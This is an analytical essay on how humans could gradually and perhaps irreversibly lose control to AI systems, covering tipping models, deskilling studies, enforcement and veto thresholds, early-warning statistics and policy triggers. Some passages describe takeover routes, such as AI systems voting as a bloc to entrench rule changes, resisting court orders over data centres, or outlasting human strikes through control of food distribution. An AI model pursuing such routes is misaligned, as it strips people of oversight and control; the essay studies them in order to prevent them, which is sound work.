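In a tipping model, the direction of change depends on the level:

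$$\frac{ds}{dt} = k\,s\,(1-s)\,(s-s^*)$$

Here *s\** is a threshold, set at 0.4 for this example. The share grows above 0.4 and shrinks below it. With *k* = 0.2, a share of 0.5 rises to 0.9 in about 40 years, while a share of 0.35 falls to 0.1 in about 50. The collapse begins slowly, since a share of 0.35 loses less than a quarter of a percentage point in the first year, about a third of what it would lose in the steady model.

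If the human share falls below 0.4, it won't recover by itself, but people may still be able to restore it with effort. Suppose they can add up to 4% of their current share each year, for example by buying back companies or retraining staff. They can then recover from any level above about 0.16. Below that level, which is the irreversibility threshold in this example, even their full effort wouldn't be enough.

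### What could make a loss feed on itself

Lost skills are one reason to take the tipping model seriously. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) models human capability and the rate at which people delegate work to AI. In the model, people learn from the tasks they do themselves, and they learn faster if they already know more. They forget in proportion to how much they delegate, and they delegate more when AI outperforms them or when everyone around them is delegating. If AI isn't too capable, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one people reach. Once their skill is close to zero, taking the AI away doesn't restore it, because they have almost nothing to build on.

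In those equations, skill can regrow from any amount above zero, so the loss is very slow to reverse but not permanent. If skill grew by 20% a year, recovering to 0.5 would take about 3.5 years from 0.25, but 31 years from 0.001. The assumption that learning requires existing skill is doubtful for individuals, who all start with none, but more plausible for a society, which needs teachers. If the last engineers who can run a power grid by hand retire, their successors have to learn from manuals or from the AI system they want to replace.

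*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) finds a similar boundary between lasting skill and lasting dependence in its model, even when people also learn from the AI. As AI improves, more starting points lead to lost skill, even though the assistance seems beneficial for longer. The paper describes its model as stylised and uncalibrated, so the result is a reason to look for a boundary but doesn't show where one would be.

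Political influence can also reinforce itself. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits opposing limits on AI, and each limit they defeat leaves them with more to spend. This feedback works in both directions, as in the tipping model. Voters who still control a parliament can reserve certain decisions for people, which makes it easier for them to keep that control.

A third mechanism is dependence on systems that cannot be switched off without serious harm. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a shutdown works only if people notice the danger in time, can reach the components responsible, and can stop them without creating a worse hazard. Stopping one copy of a system may achieve little if other copies keep running elsewhere, or if people and machines have already acted on its output. Shutting a system down also becomes more hazardous as more institutions rely on it. If a third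 of a region's hospitals rely on one AI system, the others can take their patients while engineers repair it, but if all but one rely on it, the remaining hospital cannot take everyone.

### Whether people lose skills and regain them

Some of the little direct evidence on lost skills comes from colonoscopies. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI tools can highlight suspicious areas on the screen.

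Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The study compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

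The study was observational, so something other than lost skill could explain the fall. Zhou notes that the patients differed between the two periods and that the study doesn't report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which affects how much they find. However, the second period had a higher proportion of men, who are more likely to have adenomas, and this should have raised the detection rate, not lowered it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

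*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. The researchers measured how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before, 26.7% with AI and 27.2% after they stopped using it. For inexperienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, in the same order. After adjusting for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group.

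This trial and the Polish study appear to conflict, but both could be right if doctors become less attentive while AI is in regular use and recover when they stop using it. The Polish centres were still using AI for other patients during the second period, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The Norwegian trial may also have missed a decline. Its confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, nearly as large as the Polish one, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence inconsistent.

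That would be encouraging, but these were trained doctors who had used AI for months. The studies don't show what would happen to doctors who had never worked without it, or to a hospital with nobody left to train them.

### Four candidate thresholds

Losing a majority is probably the least important of the candidate thresholds, though it is the most obvious. Half of the total matters specially only in decisions made by simple majority vote. Nothing special happens when the human share of land or spending drops below 50%. Even in a vote, a united bloc of AIs or humans could have most of the power with 40%. Shareholders who fall to 49% may also be able to buy more shares the following year.

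Losing a veto matters more because a veto protects the rules. Suppose amending a constitution takes two-thirds of the votes and humans hold 34%. If their share falls to 33% and the AI systems all vote together, those systems can amend the constitution and could raise the requirement for future amendments to 90%. After losing one percentage point, humans would need to gain 57 to undo that change. A gradual decline can therefore suddenly become much harder to reverse. Keeping a veto, however, doesn't let people recover what they have already lost.

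Votes and property titles work only if somebody enforces them. A government could test whether it can still enforce the law with a court order that an AI system had reason to resist, such as an order to hand over a data centre. If officials can carry out the order, even people with few resources have a way to regain a share of control, because a government can tax and redistribute. Enforcement might fail in stages, with courts still settling disputes between neighbours long after they had lost the power to enforce orders over data centres. Societies have restored order after their legal systems broke down, but the people with weapons were human, and others could persuade, pay or replace them. Of the four candidates, losing enforcement seems the most likely to prevent recovery, because all the peaceful ways of regaining a share depend on enforcement.

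The remaining candidate is the point at which AI systems could run their own supply chains, mining metals, making chips and repairing power stations without people. After that, people who lost control could no longer regain it by going on strike. The machines' self-sufficiency wouldn't by itself lower the human share, since people could still direct every mine and factory.

AI systems might not need full self-sufficiency to survive a strike, because the side that can hold out longer has the advantage. If a tenth of their chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, AI systems would still have 59% of them after five years. A city without deliveries would run short of food within weeks. AI systems that controlled food distribution could therefore outlast a strike well before they could make their own chips.

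None of these events corresponds to a fixed value of the human share. A country could lose the power of enforcement with a share of 0.7 or still have it at 0.1. These events would probably come well before the end state that Moon and Boudreaux describe, in which one coalition decides everything.

### Passing the point of no return early

People could lose the chance to prevent a decline before they can see it. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, Kokotajlo argues that the date that matters for planning is when people working to reduce AI risk can no longer reduce it significantly. That date could come years before AI systems have any political control. In one of his examples, a superhuman AI system is still confined, but nobody knows how to align it and rival developers are about to release their own. In another, fairly weak AI systems earn so much money that opposition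 to slowing their development is too strong. In the third, persuasion tools have made politics so tribal that governments can't take the danger seriously. In each case, humans would still hold nearly all offices and property.

The tipping model can produce the same pattern if the threshold moves. Suppose the share starts at 0.5 and the threshold at 0.4, but improving AI raises the threshold by one percentage point a year. The share rises for about 14 years, reaching 0.54, then begins to fall as the threshold overtakes it. If nobody could have stopped the threshold from rising, the point of no return came while the share was still rising.

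Kokotajlo allows that influence might disappear gradually over several years, and that this may already have begun. If people's chance of changing course falls from 60% to 50% to 40%, there is no particular day on which they lost their influence. His definition also concerns what one group of people can do, so a government or a frightened public might still act after that group had run out of options.

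### Accumulating damage

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a different account of how gradual harm could end in permanent loss. Under its accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover, even without a takeover.

The paper illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated fakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and criminals can break into ordinary household devices. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, governments that nobody trusts can't coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

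In the tipping model, earlier damage of this kind would raise the threshold, and the cyberattack would be a sudden drop in the human share of control. A drop from 0.6 to 0.5 is temporary if the threshold is 0.4, but if earlier damage has raised the threshold to 0.55, the same drop leads to collapse. The human share can fall even if AI systems gain nothing, because there may be nobody directing the power stations any more.

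One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is much more interconnected, so a local crisis can become global, as COVID-19 did. This explains how a collapse could spread, but not why it would last. Economies largely recovered from the pandemic's disruption, partly because the same connections carried vaccines and money.

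Sienicki and Sienicki's failure-mode analysis from October 2026 treats permanence as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It scores human agency from 0 to 1 and also sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's direction, and they have no realistic means of restoring it. Neither heavy dependence on AI nor a temporary loss of control meets the second condition. For example, a country with an agency score of 0.2 could be safer than one at 0.6 if it had kept trained staff and working alternatives and the other had not.

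To call a loss of influence irreversible, researchers have to explain what blocks every realistic path to recovery. If people have had little influence for 50 years, researchers can report that, but the duration alone doesn't prove the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki set no level of agency below which recovery becomes impossible.

They also warn against judging safety only by the share of crises that are recoverable. Suppose 100 crises are possible and 10 of them would be permanent. If better safeguards prevent 50 of the recoverable ones, the permanent share rises from 10% to 20%, even though the number of possible permanent crises is still 10.

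### Early-warning statistics

Scientists who study lakes, forests and the climate usually look for slower recovery from small disturbances as a sign that a system is approaching a tipping point. In the tipping model, suppose the human share is close to 1 and a software failure briefly lowers it. People regain half of the loss in about six years if the threshold is 0.4, but in about 35 years if it is 0.9.

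Slower recovery raises two statistics that researchers can calculate from a series of measurements. Autocorrelation, which measures how closely each value resembles the one before, rises because old losses persist. Here the correlation between one year's value and the next would rise from 0.89 to 0.98. Variance, which measures how widely the values spread, rises because new losses arrive before people have made up the old ones. If random shocks of the same size kept arriving each year, variance would become about five times as large.

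A single civilisation may provide too little data to detect this. Suppose researchers had perfect annual figures for two 50-year periods, one with each threshold. The autocorrelations would differ by 0.09, but the standard error of that difference would be about 0.07 by the usual approximation, so the researchers couldn't confidently tell the two periods apart. Nobody has even one year of such figures today.

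Researchers also couldn't find out how often the method fails, because they have only one civilisation to study. An ecologist can compare a stressed lake with an undisturbed one nearby, or check past warnings against many other lakes. Without such comparisons, a rise in variance might mean that a tipping point is near or only that the decade had unusually large shocks. A sudden war could also push the share past the threshold without any slowing beforehand. Kasirzadeh lists how to identify early-warning signals as an open question and suggests testing models against historical data and controlled experiments.

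Smaller organisations could supply more cases. Researchers could record how long hundreds of hospitals take to resume normal work after an AI system fails, and whether that time lengthens as staff rely more on AI. But hospitals that use the same supplier may all fail together, so they would provide less evidence than the same number of independent cases. Hospitals can also recover by hiring people from elsewhere, which civilisation as a whole can't do.

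### Minimum levels of human participation

Governments can set a limit without knowing exactly where a threshold is. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation, which would depend on what each area needs for its decisions to be legitimate and reversible. The minimum could be much higher for military command than for booking hotel rooms. They also propose that bodies such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology track the make-up of decisive groups alongside the reliability and security of AI systems.

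Such a minimum can act as a trigger, a level at which a government has agreed in advance to do something, such as pausing further automation. The trigger has to be above the danger level because governments take time to act:

$$s_{\text{trigger}} = s_{\text{max}} + v\,T$$

Here *s*_max is the highest plausible value of the threshold, *v* is how fast the share is falling, and *T* is how long a response takes. If the threshold might be as high as 0.5, the share is falling by two percentage points a year, and a response takes five years, the trigger should be 0.6. The drawback of a high trigger is that a country would give up useful automation to avoid a threshold that might turn out to be 0.2 or not exist at all.

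A trigger could also be based on what staff can do instead of how many there are. Moon and Boudreaux advise organisations to assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires keeping the necessary expertise and institutions. An electricity company could test this by having staff run part of the grid without AI for one day a month. If they could no longer keep it stable, the company would have to stop automating and train more people. The drills would also give staff the kind of practice that *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* says protects against losing skill.

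### How surveys ask about permanent disempowerment

AI researchers have estimated the probability of a permanent loss in surveys that don't define it closely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, which included a question on how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered this question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high probabilities.

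The 2026 paper reports answers to a similar question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. The median answer before the event was in the 40% to 60% range. This is weak evidence of how expert opinion has changed, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording was slightly different, and people picked a range instead of writing a number. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researchers' survey ran again in 2024 and results were coming soon, so 2023 is the latest year with a published figure for this question among the sources here.

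Answers depend on the wording even within the 2023 survey. IFLScience quotes the survey's finding that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw more than a 10% chance of extinction or severe disempowerment. By comparison, 38% gave at least a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction. Some respondents may have expected a kind of disempowerment that they didn't consider extremely bad, though differences in format could also explain the gap.

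The main question combines extinction with disempowerment, so someone who expects only extinction can give the same answer as someone who expects only disempowerment. It also leaves "severe" undefined. Respondents who expect humans to live comfortably with 5% of all resources could disagree about whether that counts. Because the question covers only permanent losses, answers should exclude even a large loss if people could later reverse it.

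Separate questions would be easier to interpret. A survey could ask how likely it is that humans will direct less than a tenth of the world's resources in 2100, and then how likely it is that, in that case, they could not regain a larger share even if they tried. A forecaster who answered 40% and 25% would put the chance of both at 10%, and someone who disagreed could say which estimate they disputed.
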